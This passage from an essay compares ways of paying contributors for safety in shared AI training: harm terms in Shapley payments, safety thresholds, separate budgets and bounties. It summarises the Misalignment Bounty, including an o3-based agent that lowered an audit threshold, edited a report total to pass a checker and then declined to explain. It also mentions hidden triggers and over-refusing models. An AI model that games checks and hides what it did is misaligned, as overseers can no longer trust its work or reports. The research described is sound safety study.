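Safety data needs checking too. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) analysed 200 training examples meant to teach a model when to refuse, and found that many mainly affected something else. Retraining without those examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with using the full set. The paper's explanation of why each example matters is unreliable, because it rests on a simplified model of refusal that predicted the right outcome only 69.6% of the time on one set of prompts, where always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. The retraining result doesn't depend on that explanation, and it suggests that a flat fee per refusal example would buy a fair amount of useless data.

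### Three ways to pay for safety

A payer can put harm into the score, require a safety test before paying anyone, or pay for safety work from a separate budget.

Suppose the supplier whose data adds 6 points of accuracy and 2 of harm works with a filterer who can remove all the harm without losing any accuracy. If payments include a harm term and are set by the Shapley value, the two split the credit for the removal. If the supplier joins first, it adds 2 points of harm and the filterer then removes them. If the filterer joins first, no harm appears. Averaging over the two orders, the Shapley value assigns the supplier 1 point of harm and credits the filterer with removing 1.

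| Rule | Supplier's pay | Filterer's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6 | 0 |
| Harm in the score, weight 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Harm in the score, weight 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Model worth nothing if harm exceeds 1 | 3 | 3 |

Subtracting harm from the score automatically pays contributors who filter out harmful data, and it gives every contributor a reason to reduce harm a little further. It also lets contributors offset added harm with added accuracy. If each point of harm cancels one point of accuracy, data that adds 20 points of accuracy and 10 of harm still earns 10 points, though the payer may not want such a model at any price. A model that refuses every request does no measurable harm, so the rule will overpay for data that teaches a model to refuse too much unless the accuracy test includes enough innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

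A safety threshold rules out that trade. If the payer applies it to each contribution separately, contributors gain nothing by being safer than the limit requires. With a limit of 1 point, ten contributors who each add 0.9 points all pass, and together they may add 9. Testing contributions individually also leaves the filterer unpaid. The broker in the gradient market accepted or rejected each update, and most of the rules that did reject sellers turned away many honest ones.

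The payer can instead apply the threshold to the finished model, as in the last row of the table. The supplier's data is then worth nothing without the filterer, so each earns 3. But if the data had contained 0.9 points of harm instead of 2, the filterer would have earned nothing. Near the limit, a small error in the harm test can therefore determine whether the filterer gets half the total payment or nothing. In a large project, one saboteur could push the model over the limit and leave everybody unpaid, so a threshold on the whole model suits a group like MELLODDY better than a group of strangers.

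**A separate budget** means the payer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between accuracy and harm. The payer can agree a fee with red-teamers and pay it even if their search finds nothing. The other two designs can't do this, because a search that finds nothing doesn't change the model's score.

Paying from that budget according to the harm removed invites a different trick. Suppose one operator owns both the supplier and the filterer, and each earns its leave-one-out value at a harm weight of 4. With the filter in place, the supplier's data is worth 6. Without the filter, the model would be worth −2, so the filter is worth 8. The operator collects 14 for a model worth 6 by supplying harmful data and then filtering it. The Shapley value would pay the operator 6 in total, the same as it would earn for supplying clean data. A payer with a separate budget could prevent this by paying only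 people who have no share in the data, if it can find out who owns what.

None of these designs detects a hidden trigger, but a payer can hold back part of every payment for some months while red-teamers look for one. The payer can then add any trigger they find to the harm test. Linearity makes it simple to correct the payments, since each contributor's pay changes by their value on the new question. The delay is hardest on contributors with high running costs, such as the participants in Covenant-72B who rented processors by the hour.

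### Bounties

Gauntlet, IOTA and Teutonic pay for lower loss or for completed work, and their payment formulas include no term for harm. The clearest examples of payment for safety work are bounties, which pay outsiders for each problem they find in a model.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran in August and September 2025. Entrants submitted a task and a sealed software environment in which an AI agent would do something its user had not intended. The organisers ran each submission with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, used a language model to look for real misbehaviour in the logs, and then judged the entries themselves. They received 295 submissions and paid a total of $3,750 for nine of them, with one earning $1,000, three earning $500 each and five earning $250 each.

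Turtayev and colleagues report a mild form of gaming as a limitation of the design. Entrants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria, and provoking an agent on purpose differs from finding it misbehaving in normal use. One criterion was that misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompts, yet the report marks nudges and suggestive phrases in some of the winning prompts. In one winning entry, the agent released a program it was supposed to destroy, but the entrant had scripted the program's pleas. Submissions were also judged on their potential to go viral, so the bounty paid partly for a good story. That suited its aim of raising awareness, but a project that wants a safer model would need to pay for something else. The organisers published the submissions so that others could test variations.

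One of the winning entries also shows how a threshold can fail. The agent had to audit a list of transactions, and a checking program rejected its report for flagging too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspiciously large payment from 10,000 to 1,000, changed the total in the report by hand, and passed. It found and fixed a real fault in the audit software, but it never restored the original threshold. When questioned afterwards, it declined to explain how it had done the task. Contributors whose pay depends on passing a safety test have the same incentive to change the threshold if they can influence what the test counts as harm.

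Bounties for biased behaviour in AI systems have similar problems. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five such programmes. Organisers risk receiving more submissions than they can handle, many of them false, and checking each claim takes a lot of work. A small reward attracts nobody, while a very large one attracts superficial investigations and false reports, and may encourage malicious behaviour. The tea.xyz flood suggests that a project that paid automatically could receive 150,000 submissions, far too many for human judges like Palisade's, who could cope with 295.

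A company that runs a bounty and decides which reports are valid has a reason to reject the most serious ones. According to the survey, a bounty may show that the company has to rebuild its model on a new dataset or withdraw it, which would cost far more than any reward.
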